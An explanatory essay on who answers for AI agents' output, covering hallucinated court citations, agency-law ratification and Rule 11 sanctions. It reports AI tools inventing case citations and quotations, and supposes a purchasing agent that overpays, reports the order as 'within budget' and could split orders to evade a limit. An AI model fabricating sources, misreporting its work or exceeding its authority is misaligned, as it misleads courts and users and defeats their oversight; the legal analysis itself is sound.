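# Who Is Responsible When a Person Adopts an AI Agent's Output as Their Own?

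## What is the rule of full responsibility, and what would it mean for it to work?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. People now use agents to draft court briefs, scientific papers and computer code, then sign, file or publish the results under their own names. When the work contains errors, most institutions that receive it hold the person who adopted it responsible. Under this full-responsibility rule, a person who adopts AI output answers for it exactly as if they had produced it unaided. A person adopts output by presenting or approving it as their own, whether by signing, filing or publishing it, merging it into a software project, or keeping the benefit of it.

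Suppose a lawyer with a brief due on Friday asks an AI agent to write it. Within the hour she has twenty pages with thirty citations. She skims them, finds that they read well, and signs and files the brief. One of the cited cases does not exist. The opposing lawyer spends half a day looking for it and then tells the judge.

Lawyers call such an invented reference a hallucinated citation. The first high-profile instance in a US court was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026, based on a database maintained by the scholar Damien Charlotin. About 60% of those cases involved people who had no lawyer.

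One of the real cases comes close to the example. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, which a federal judge in Louisiana decided in May 2026, a lawyer had Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, write a brief. A law clerk read the draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer told Claude to correct them, Claude produced more inventions, and he filed that second version without review. The ruling appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog. The lawyer "took full responsibility", the judge commended his candour, and then sanctioned him $1,000 all the same. (False quotations are a separate error from a nonexistent case, and harder to spot.)

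Courts, journals and software projects each have their own version of the rule. Under Rule 11 of US federal civil procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it (quoted in Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). Florida's state courts now go further. Since June 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it exist and that it cites them accurately (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026, *In re*). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance for medical journals from an international committee of editors, makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of AI-assisted text and bars authors from listing an AI as an author. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires anyone who submits AI-written code to the project to review all of it, sign it off personally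 and take "full responsibility" for it.

The companies that sell the tools put the same rule in their contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of such contracts, quotes OpenAI's terms, under which users own the output and "must evaluate Output for accuracy".

The rule holds adopters responsible "exactly as if they had produced it unaided," but in practice this means giving them an author's duty to know whether the text is true, without treating them as if they had an author's knowledge. A lawyer who invented a case herself and cited it would be lying to the court. Nobody accused the lawyer in *Brooks* of that. The judge faulted him for failing to read the authorities he relied on.

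### Why the output can be fluent and false

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and a person has to do something with the result. An AI agent, as Riedl and Desai (2025) define it in *AI Agents and the Law*, also acts on its surroundings in pursuit of an objective. It repeatedly takes in information, acts through a tool and takes in the result. The lawyer's agent might search a database, open some cases, write a section, revise it and save the file. Her instructions cannot cover every step, as with Riedl and Desai's example of a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. They also warn against confusing such software with an agent in law, a person who consents to act for another and can face penalties for misbehaving.

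*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains the statistical origin of the falsehoods. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model can learn recurring patterns, such as spelling and grammar, from that text, but not one-off facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. The form of a legal citation (two parties, a volume number, a court, a year) is highly regular, but the facts that fill it are arbitrary, so a false citation can look exactly like a true one.

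Later training removes many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models hinder this. Most give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always answers scores better than one that abstains when unsure. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini. But it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

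Searching a database reduces an AI tool's hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. The UNC librarian cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with built-in retrieval, though those tools are now old.

The wording doesn't reveal the error either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". A reader who trusted only the unhedged answers would still have been wrong 40% of the time. These were not the strongest models available, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so we can infer little about a leading agent's error rate from these results. The finding that matters to somebody skimming a brief is that most wrong answers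 carried no hedge.

### Three ways of adopting AI output

How much a person knows about what they adopt varies a great deal, and the full-responsibility rule treats all of it alike.

In approval after reading, the person reads the output and then accepts it. The lawyer in the example only just fits this category. But a person can read output without checking it. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports on a Kansas federal case in which one lawyer read the filings but did not check the citations, although he had already found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

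A person who approves an output without reading it adds only their name to it. Two other lawyers in the Kansas case signed documents they had not read. Software developers face a similar situation many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

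Advance permission covers acts that the person never sees. Suppose the lawyer, busy with a trial, tells her agent to file any routine motion that falls due that week. She first learns of the false citation from the judge. A user can now give advance permission by leaving a setting unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, in August 2026 the company made "auto mode", in which an automated classifier screens the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Many users had already been giving such permission deliberately. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it even more freedom.

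The vendors' contracts fit this last situation badly. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), the AI section of GitHub's terms of service makes the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating any output before use, and doesn't contain the words "agent" or "autonomous". Yet GitHub offers an agent that proposes code changes in a customer's project. The duty to review can be met only if someone looks at the output before it is used.

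One piece of work can pass through more than one of these. In *Brooks*, a clerk read the first draft and nobody read the second.

### Liability, answerability and blame

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here, and a lot of confusion comes from switching between them. Liability is a legal duty to pay or suffer a sanction, and it can exist without moral fault. Answerability is a duty to the people affected to explain and justify what happened. Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism, which philosophers usually think requires control over the outcome and knowledge of what one was doing.

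In *Brooks*, the same man bore all three. He paid, he explained himself, and the judge found his trust in Claude "difficult to fathom" because he already knew it had invented quotations.

Suppose instead that the lawyer looks up all thirty cases in a commercial database, and the database itself contains the fake one. This could happen, because after the judge in *Mata* attached an invented case to his opinion as a warning, both major US legal databases briefly loaded its full text, complete with links. The lawyer has done nearly everything anyone could ask and deserves little blame, but she may still owe a fine. Under Florida's rule, the signer certifies "to the best of the signer's knowledge" that a filing has good grounds, but certifies without that qualification that the authorities exist. Sanctions there are at the court's discretion, and a sensible judge might impose none. She would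 have a much better defence under Rule 11, which requires a reasonable inquiry.

A person can also answer for an error without being held liable, or be held liable without giving a straight answer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a magistrate judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court case, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and found much of her explanation not credible.

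Blame without liability is probably the most common combination. If another lawyer skims and signs in the same way and all thirty of her cases happen to exist, she has been just as careless as the lawyer in the example, but nobody will ever ask her about it.

### Four tests

For the full-responsibility rule to work as a system of accountability, four things would have to be true:

1. Someone identifiable answers for the error.
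2. That person could have prevented it.
3. Errors become rarer.
4. The people whom the error harmed get back what they lost.

A signature on a document shows who is responsible for it, but responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent acts without signing anything. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, describes responsibility in these systems as "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". It leaves open whether responsibility should fall on the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent.

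The person who adopts the output has to be able to prevent the error in practice. The lawyer with the Friday deadline could have looked up thirty cases in an afternoon, but a junior colleague who gets the brief ten minutes before filing, with instructions to sign, wouldn't have time to check them.

It is difficult to measure whether errors become rarer. The number of known cases rises when more lawyers use AI, and also when opponents and judges get better at catching errors. As the UNC librarian points out, the databases include only cases where someone got caught and a court reported it. A better measure would be errors per AI-assisted filing, but that is much harder to obtain than a count of known cases.

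As for repayment, the false citation in the example takes up half a day of the opposing side's time and some of the judge's, and the client may lose the motion because of it. Fines often don't compensate anyone for these losses. The $2,500 in *Fletcher* went to the clerk of the court. Other courts have tried to make lawyers repay the people they harmed. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the lawyers had to reimburse their opponents more than $30,000 in fees, on top of double costs and punitive sanctions of $15,000 each. But lawyers don't always pay when ordered to. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who gave the opponents who had uncovered his false citations the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In October 2026 they had to get a further order from the judge.

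A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a firm paid one employee to sign everything, there would always be an identifiable person to hold responsible, but that person couldn't prevent any errors. An insurance fund could repay every victim even as errors became more common.

### The reasons for the rule, and the worry about it

Courts have found clarity the most persuasive reason for the rule. If the signer answers for all of the text, nobody has to find out which program wrote which sentence. The court that decided *Fletcher* once considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Many commenters replied that lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information, and the court dropped the idea. Florida forbade its lower courts to demand separate disclosures of AI use.

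The rule also prevents people from excusing an error by blaming the software. Software cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, so if a lawyer could pass the fault to it, the other side would have nobody to pursue. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

The lawyer is also the last person who can look up the thirty cases before they reach the court. If she bears all the consequences of a false one, she has an incentive to spend the afternoon checking them.

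The main worry about the rule is that it can make people responsible for output they don't really control. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, assigns accountability to humans, provided that the reviewer has time, criteria, access to evidence, training and the authority to reject the output. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless" and serves as a "liability buffer" for a badly designed system. Dropping the rule is also risky. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it has little effect, and philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for moral responsibility.

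This objection does little to help the lawyer who skimmed her brief, since thirty searches would have saved her. It is stronger for a developer who approves several hundred commands a day, and stronger still for a user whose agent acts overnight under a default setting.

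## Does agency law bind a person who approves what an AI agent did?

Long before software could act for people, courts developed the doctrine of ratification to deal with employees and brokers who exceeded their instructions and whose employers or clients then went along with it. Under this doctrine, a person who affirms an earlier act that someone else did on their behalf is responsible for it as if they had authorised it in advance. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and has the power to change the principal's legal position.

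Approving an AI agent's finished work closely resembles ratification in agency law. The doctrine of ratification probably doesn't apply to software, because it requires the agent to be a person or a company. It is still useful here because it sets out in detail what someone must know before their approval binds them.

The usual starting point in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Sections 4.01 to 4.08 deal with ratification. DeMott, a law professor who led the drafting as the Restatement's Reporter, describes the doctrine in *Ratification* as useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory. She attributes this to two aims that sometimes conflict: holding a principal responsible only for what she consented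 to, and being fair to the outsider who dealt with her agent.

### What counts as ratifying

The simplest way to ratify an act is to say so, but conduct can be enough. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a jury instruction, describe ratification as a choice to adopt an act "as his own". A court can infer that choice from conduct that makes sense only if the person meant to approve the act.

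Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by accepting its benefit, knowing that somebody incurred it for them without authority. But the benefit matters mainly as evidence of approval. In *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), a sales contract dispute under New Jersey law, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that taking benefits under a contract is evidence that the company accepted that the contract existed. The company had treated the contract as valid, accepted its benefits and waited six months to disown it, and the trial court thought this was enough. The Delaware Supreme Court saw no error in that reasoning, but it sent the case back because a clause in the company's own founding agreement might have made the contract void, and nobody can ratify a void act.

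Silence is harder to interpret. DeMott points out that a principal who learns everything and says nothing hasn't yet shown consent, unless past dealings would lead the outsider to take silence for a yes. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris examines fifteen Supreme Court cases to see how this fits with contract law, which normally requires a person to show assent before an obligation arises. Under Section 4.08, a person who gives the appearance of having ratified may lose the right to deny it if an outsider reasonably relies on that appearance and ends up worse off.

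Ratification takes effect from the time of the original act, which gives the principal a valuable option. If a broker buys wheat for her without permission, she can wait a week, then approve the purchase if the price has risen or refuse it if the price has fallen. DeMott describes several limits on this. Under section 4.05, the seller can withdraw at any time before she ratifies, and her ratification has no effect if circumstances have changed so much that binding him would be unfair. English law doesn't let the seller withdraw. German law lets him demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. To ratify under section 4.04, the principal must have existed at the time of the act and have legal capacity when she ratifies, whereas English law requires capacity at both times.

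A principal also cannot ratify only the favourable part of a deal. Under Section 4.07, she must ratify the whole transaction, and if her agent obtained it by misrepresentation, she takes on the legal consequences of that too. But ratifying one act doesn't require ratifying another, entirely different one, according to the notes to the UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019), a North Carolina jury instruction. If these rules applied to software, a developer who merged an AI agent's bug fix would not also have ratified the agent's deletion of a database that morning.

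A principal who ratifies usually also loses her claim against the agent. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), a jury awarded a woman $30,000 against Rodrigues, which was part of what she had paid to clear a loan that involved forgeries. The California Supreme Court held that he owed her no damages because she had ratified the forgeries. Section 4.02 makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. DeMott gives the Restatement's example of an agent who lends the principal's money without permission to somebody who then goes bankrupt. If the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover some of the money, the agent is still liable to her.

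### What the principal has to know

A principal who ratifies an agent's act without knowing the material facts isn't bound by the ratification, unless she was aware that she lacked that knowledge and chose to ratify anyway. *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a federal appeals decision from the Ninth Circuit about spam text messages, quotes the Restatement's commentary on this rule.

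The rule dates back to at least 1897, when the Arkansas Supreme Court decided *Martin v. Hickman*. An agent had exceeded his authority in buying some property, and the principal received it and sold it on before learning what the agent had done. The court held that the principal had not ratified the purchase, even though he had profited from it.

DeMott gives a more recent case, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), to show how specific the consent must be. A lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered the full $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. A Colorado appeals court would not accept that without further inquiry into the facts, because nothing he had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify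 the settlement.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a civil jury instruction, sets a stricter standard than the Restatement. It makes a principal liable only if she made a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the agent's acts while she had "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The comment beneath it relies on cases from 1963 and 1974 and on the previous edition of the Restatement. The comment doesn't mention principals who approve acts while aware that they don't know all the facts.

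### A thousand inner tubes

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop tells her AI purchasing agent to buy 1,000 inner tubes at no more than $4 each, which is the market price. The agent orders them at $6, so the bill is $6,000 instead of $4,000. The tubes arrive and she keeps them.

Assume for now that the law treats the software as it would a human buyer. The buyer had no actual authority to pay $6, because the owner had forbidden it. He might still have had apparent authority, which exists when the owner's own words or conduct lead the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer may place the order. To rule that out, suppose she had told the supplier in writing that any order above $5,000 needed her approval. The supplier can then hold her to the price only if she ratified the order.

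First, suppose she reads the invoice, grumbles and puts the tubes on sale. Because she has kept the goods knowing the quantity, the price and her own limit, she owes $6,000, as if she had agreed to it on the day of the order. She can't keep the tubes and insist on paying $4 each, because that would ratify only the part she likes. If a human agent had placed the order, she would probably also lose her claim against him for the extra $2,000.

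Now suppose she never sees the price. The agent's report reads "1,000 inner tubes ordered, within budget", the invoice goes into a payments folder, and she sells every tube before anybody opens it. She has had the full benefit of the order, but she hasn't ratified it because, like the principal in *Martin v. Hickman*, she learned the truth only when it was too late to send anything back. Under the separate law of unjust enrichment, she would probably owe the tubes' fair value of about $4,000, which is about $2,000 less than the order price. If 600 tubes were still in the stockroom when the invoice turned up, she would have to decide quickly whether to keep them. If she kept selling them, a court could well find that she had ratified the order and owed the price of all 1,000.

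Finally, suppose the supplier emails her: "Thanks for accepting our new price. Invoice attached." She suspects bad news, decides she'd rather not know, and sells the tubes without opening the attachment. She knows no more about the price than she did when the invoice lay in the folder, but this time she owes $6,000. Under the commentary on section 4.06, a principal assumes the risk of ignorance if she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and ratified without investigating.

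In one of the Restatement's examples, a principal knows that the chandelier her agent bought without authority came out of an old building, and she ratifies the purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, she bears the expense. In another example, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of the company's new return policy and better products. The principal knows there is no new policy and the products haven't improved, but she ratifies the contract anyway. She has taken the risk that her agent lied to the customer.

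If jurors took the jury instruction literally, they would let the shop owner off in this last version, because she didn't have full and complete knowledge. That odd result would reward her for deliberately leaving the attachment closed, and it would conflict with what the same court wrote in *Kristensen*. A judge with evidence of deliberate ignorance would presumably adapt the instruction. But the two standards do lead to different outcomes for people who approve AI work without reading it, since the instruction as worded gives them more protection the less they read.

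### Signing without reading

A person who signs an AI-written document unread is in much the same position as the shop owner with the unopened attachment. If anything, their position is worse, because she had to draw an inference from an email, whereas someone who hasn't read a document almost certainly knows they haven't. The commentary's exception for principals who ratify knowing that they lack knowledge fits this person almost exactly. They only need to know that they haven't read the document, even if they don't know that its third citation is false.

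If Claude could legally have been his agent, the lawyer in *Brooks*, who filed Claude's second draft without review, would have been bound on two grounds. He knew that he hadn't read the draft, and he knew that Claude had invented quotations in the first one, which would have led any reasonable person to investigate the second.

A person who reads the work with care and still misses an error is a harder case, because they believe that they know what they are approving. Whether they assumed the risk depends on what warning signs they had, and the judges in *Kristensen* were fairly lenient toward the person approving. One defendant, a marketing company called Click Media, had hired another company, AC Referral, to find potential borrowers. AC Referral sent people text messages that broke federal law. Click Media knew that AC Referral might use text messages, and their contract required AC Referral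 to comply with the relevant statute. The plaintiff argued that this should have prompted Click Media to check. The judges disagreed because text marketing was commonplace, and knowing that an agent does something commonplace is not a red flag. Click Media later contacted AC Referral about allegedly unlawful messages, but the judges disregarded this because it happened after the period that the lawsuit covered.

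By analogy, the mere fact that an AI agent wrote a document might not be a red flag either, now that agents write so many of them. The counterargument is that AC Referral had promised to obey the law, whereas the makers of AI tools tell users to check the output for accuracy. That warning gives users much more reason to investigate than a promise would. None of the courts in the cases discussed here had to choose between these arguments, and the answer might well depend on how often the particular tool makes mistakes. A person who had looked up every citation would be safe under either argument, because they did investigate.

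Ratification applies to acts that have already happened, not to permission given in advance. If a user lets an agent run overnight, the relevant concept is actual authority. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. A court can ask a human buyer what he believed about the $4 limit and judge whether that belief was reasonable. It's far from clear what the equivalent question would be for software. Other liability rules determine who pays for acts that nobody approved at all.

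### No agent, no ratification

The discussion so far has treated the software as a human buyer, which the Restatement doesn't allow. Under section 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent" on that person's behalf. Section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons, which means the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The principal has to show that she wants the agent to act for her and under her control, and the agent has to agree.

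An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't agree to take on a legal duty, even though it acts under instructions. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, concludes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's commentary on section 1.04 also states that a program cannot be one.

*Kristensen* shows that ratification fails without an agent. In December 2011 Flemming Kristensen received an unsolicited text message offering him a loan of up to $5,000, and he sued on behalf of everyone who had received such messages over about five weeks. The message had come through a chain of companies. Three payday lenders bought the details of potential borrowers from a company called LeadPile, which had bought them from Click Media. Click Media paid AC Referral and thousands of others to find the borrowers. Kristensen argued that all five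 defendants had ratified the messages by accepting the business they brought in while unreasonably failing to ask how AC Referral got it.

The judges didn't need to ask what the three lenders and LeadPile knew. AC Referral had no contract with any of them and hadn't heard of them before the lawsuit. It wasn't their agent and hadn't claimed to be, so they had nothing to ratify, whatever benefits they had taken. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), a short report of the decision, singles out this ground. Click Media did have an agency relationship with AC Referral and avoided liability only because it lacked knowledge.

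As a company, AC Referral was capable of being an agent, but it was not one for these four defendants. It had uploaded lists of phone numbers to a program that sent the messages, but the court made no ruling on software. Everyone treated the messages as AC Referral's own act, and no one suggested that the program was anyone's agent.

A supplier's lawyer might try to get around the problem by relying on the words "purported to act". An AI agent that writes "I am ordering on behalf of the bicycle shop" does purport to represent somebody in the ordinary sense, but the law reserves the role of agent for persons. A court could stretch the section to cover this, but it has little reason to, because it can hold the shop owner to the order in a simpler way.

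### Treating the AI as a tool

If the software isn't an agent, a court can treat it as a tool, like a web form or a fax machine, and treat what comes out of it as the act of the person using it. The shop owner then ordered 1,000 inner tubes at $6 herself, by means of a program that she chose and set up. When a lawyer signs a brief, the signature is her own act in any case, and no doctrine about other people's acts is necessary to make her answer for it. (Courts have their own rules on what a lawyer's signature certifies.)

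This approach seems to match what happens in practice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot quoted a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions that case and an online company whose software also quoted wrong prices. The company's founder honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

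The tool approach has no knowledge requirement. If the shop owner sold all the tubes in good faith without ever seeing the price, she would owe perhaps $4,000 under the rules of ratification. Under the tool approach, the order is her own, so she owes $6,000 no matter when she opened the invoice. Contract law offers only narrow protections. A court might release her if the supplier could see that the price was a mistake, but an order at one and a half times the market price might not look like one.

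She would owe $6,000 under both approaches if she knew the price, or if she suspected it and chose not to look. Dropping the knowledge requirement doesn't hurt people who approve work unread, because it never protected them. It hurts people who took reasonable care and still didn't find out, such as a lawyer who looks up all thirty of her citations in a commercial database that itself contains the fake case. An agent's principal in that position would have a good argument that she never ratified the false citation, but the user of a tool has no such argument unless the rule she broke allows for reasonable care.

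In DeMott's terms, treating AI as a tool removes most of the protection for the principal's consent but keeps the protection for outsiders. There is a decent case for this. DeMott observes that principals hardly ever invoke ratification in the United States. Outsiders do, often to make an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing. The knowledge requirement forces them to prove what someone else knew, which a supplier dealing with an AI agent can't see. The agent's owner also chose to use it. On the other hand, a principal who loses money because a human agent disobeyed can at least try to recover it from him. The shop owner can't sue her software, and its maker has usually made her responsible by contract.

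### Three views of the analogy

Agency law as it stands doesn't apply to AI agents, and scholars disagree about how much of it is worth keeping for them.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for diagnosing the problems AI agents raise. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, the instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website it likes, when it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may hand some of the work to other agents, human or artificial. Lawyers and economists have long studied these questions in the relations between employers and employees or clients and brokers, and Kolt sorts them into problems of authority, loyalty, delegation and unequal information. The law of ratification also concerns unequal information, since when a principal doesn't know the material facts,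 her agent knows more than she does.

Kolt is much less hopeful about the usual remedies. Principals control human agents by designing their incentives, monitoring them and enforcing rules against them. These methods might not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A commission gives a human buyer a reason to bargain, and the threat of dismissal gives him a reason to respect the $4 limit, but it's hard to see how either would motivate a program. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make them more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

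Desai and Riedl, whose earlier paper warned against confusing AI agents with legal agents, think applying agency law directly is the wrong way to manage AI agents. They are responding to commentators who want society to understand the word "agent" in its legal and social sense. They see AI agents as "fundamentally software" and think agency law is most useful to engineers as a specification that lists harms to avoid and goals to meet.

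Desai and Riedl argue that ordinary software engineering can provide much of the control over AI agents. Programs deal with each other through APIs, which are fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another, and any other request fails. In the bicycle shop, the payment system could refuse any order above $4,000. A human buyer can break a rule and face the consequences, but this limit would block the order itself, so Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger than legal discipline. They also want agents to explain what they are doing, so that users can prevent a mistake or correct it afterwards. Their argument is persuasive about prevention, but it doesn't settle who bears the extra $2,000 when nobody has set the limit, or when the agent gets around it by splitting one large order into two small ones.

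A more sceptical position is that the comparison is misleading because an AI system can't owe a fiduciary duty or be held to one. The Restatement strongly supports this argument, since its definition of agency includes loyalty and section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally in everything connected with the relationship. Under section 8.06, an agent who wants the principal's consent to otherwise disloyal conduct must act in good faith and disclose every material fact that he knows or should know would affect her judgment. If he hides such facts, he breaches his duty and she can sue him. So when a court decides whether a principal knew what she was approving, it can usually assume that someone had a legal duty to be honest with her. The program that reported the shop owner's order as within budget had no such duty, so calling it her agent suggests a protection she doesn't have.

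Desai and Riedl accept a good part of this. They report that computer science's theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and they even worry that describing software as a person's representative helps those who want to argue that it has achieved general intelligence or consciousness. But they want to fix the gap. Developers already train models to act on human aims and values, which is called "value alignment", and Desai and Riedl would add fiduciary duties to that training. A trained tendency to be loyal isn't a duty, because the user can't enforce it in court, but it could still change what the user knows. If the purchasing agent had put "$6 each, $2 over your limit" at the top of its report, the shop owner would have seen the price while she could still send the tubes back.

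## How do courts hold lawyers to AI-fabricated citations they signed?

Courts can hold a lawyer responsible for a brief she signed without relying on agency law. In US federal trial courts, the main rule is Rule 11. Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court, and licensing bodies can discipline lawyers separately. These powers all predate AI chatbots. A false citation alone usually isn't enough for a sanction. The judge generally has to find that the lawyer failed to make a reasonable inquiry, and sometimes that she acted in bad faith.

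### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires at least one lawyer to sign every motion or other paper in her own name. By signing the paper, filing it or later arguing for it, she certifies that she has no improper purpose, such as delay, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge and belief, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". People without a lawyer sign for themselves and certify the same things.

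The test is objective, so sincerity is no defence. The lawyer who skimmed her brief on Friday honestly believed that its thirty cases existed, but she had made no inquiry to support that belief. In *Business Guides* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that the test applies even to clients who sign court papers themselves.

The committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule told judges to consider what was reasonable to believe at the time. A reasonable inquiry might depend on how long the signer had and whether she had to rely on her client for the facts or depended on another lawyer. These factors could excuse a good deal in a complicated dispute, but it's harder to see how they would excuse failing to look up a case by name, which takes a minute or two.

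Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 once stated that signing a paper certified that the signer had read it. In 1993 the drafters deleted this statement as unnecessary, because nobody could meet the rule's other obligations without reading the paper. So a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it hasn't made a reasonable inquiry, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The wording doesn't fit invented citations perfectly, though, because the relevant clause covers "legal contentions", and an invented case can support a correct contention. One of the invented quotations in *Fletcher*, for example, was about the need for notice and a hearing before a court imposes sanctions, which is sound law. Judge Castel (2023) took a broader approach in *Mata v. Avianca*, reasoning that a fake opinion is not existing law and that trying to persuade a court with one abuses the adversary system. Florida's new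 rule avoids the problem by covering authorities as well as arguments.

### When the opponent complains and when the judge does

The opposing lawyer who lost half a day looking for the false citation can ask the court to sanction the lawyer who filed it. He must first serve her with a separate motion describing what she did, then wait 21 days, a period lawyers call the safe harbour. If she withdraws or corrects the brief in that time, he can't file the motion. If she doesn't, he can file it, and the judge can sanction her for failing to make a reasonable inquiry, even if she was honest. The judge can also make her pay his fees.

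A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the lawyer to show cause, which means to explain why she hasn't broken the rule. Because the lawyer then has no safe harbour, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, treats the procedure as similar to contempt of court and requires the judge to find subjective bad faith. In 2005 the First Circuit, which covers much of New England, declined to adopt that requirement.

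Under Rule 11, a judge can award fees to the opponent only if the opponent moved for sanctions. When the judge acts alone, any fine under the rule goes to the court, and the opponent gets nothing for the time it lost.

The rule limits every sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others like her. According to the Federal Judicial Center's summary, the 1993 amendments made deterrence the only purpose of sanctions, created the safe harbour and let judges decide whether to impose a sanction at all. Sanctions include a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine and referral to the disciplinary authorities. A judge can't fine a client for their lawyer's bad legal argument.

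The court's inherent power doesn't depend on Rule 11. It covers conduct that the rule doesn't, such as a lie that a lawyer first tells aloud at a hearing. Because the power is so broad, the Supreme Court has told judges to use it with restraint, and they usually have to find bad faith before using it.

A person can act in bad faith without planning to deceive anyone. Bad faith includes conscious avoidance, which means knowing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. The bicycle shop owner who left the supplier's attachment closed did something similar. Foolishness, carelessness or a sincere mistake isn't enough on its own.

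### A duty the signer can't delegate

In 1989, the Supreme Court considered whose duty this is in a case about a film script. A lawyer, Ray LeFlore, had filed a complaint accusing several companies of forging his client's signature. The trial judge found that the claim had no factual basis and that nobody had investigated it properly. He imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's law firm, then later moved half to LeFlore because the firm hadn't existed for much of the case.

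In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the signing lawyer's firm owed nothing under Rule 11. Scalia (1989) wrote that the rule's purpose was to impress on the signer "his personal, nondelegable responsibility". A lawyer who signed a paper represented that he had applied his own judgment to it, and he couldn't leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner to make sure that the paper was sound. Since a lawyer can't delegate this duty even to another lawyer, she can hardly delegate it to an AI program.

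Justice Marshall dissented. He thought a judge should be able to sanction the firm as well, since this would encourage firms to monitor their lawyers and wouldn't make the signer any less careful. Marshall had no data for this, and neither did Scalia, who had replied that a lawyer who knows he will bear the whole sanction has a stronger incentive to check.

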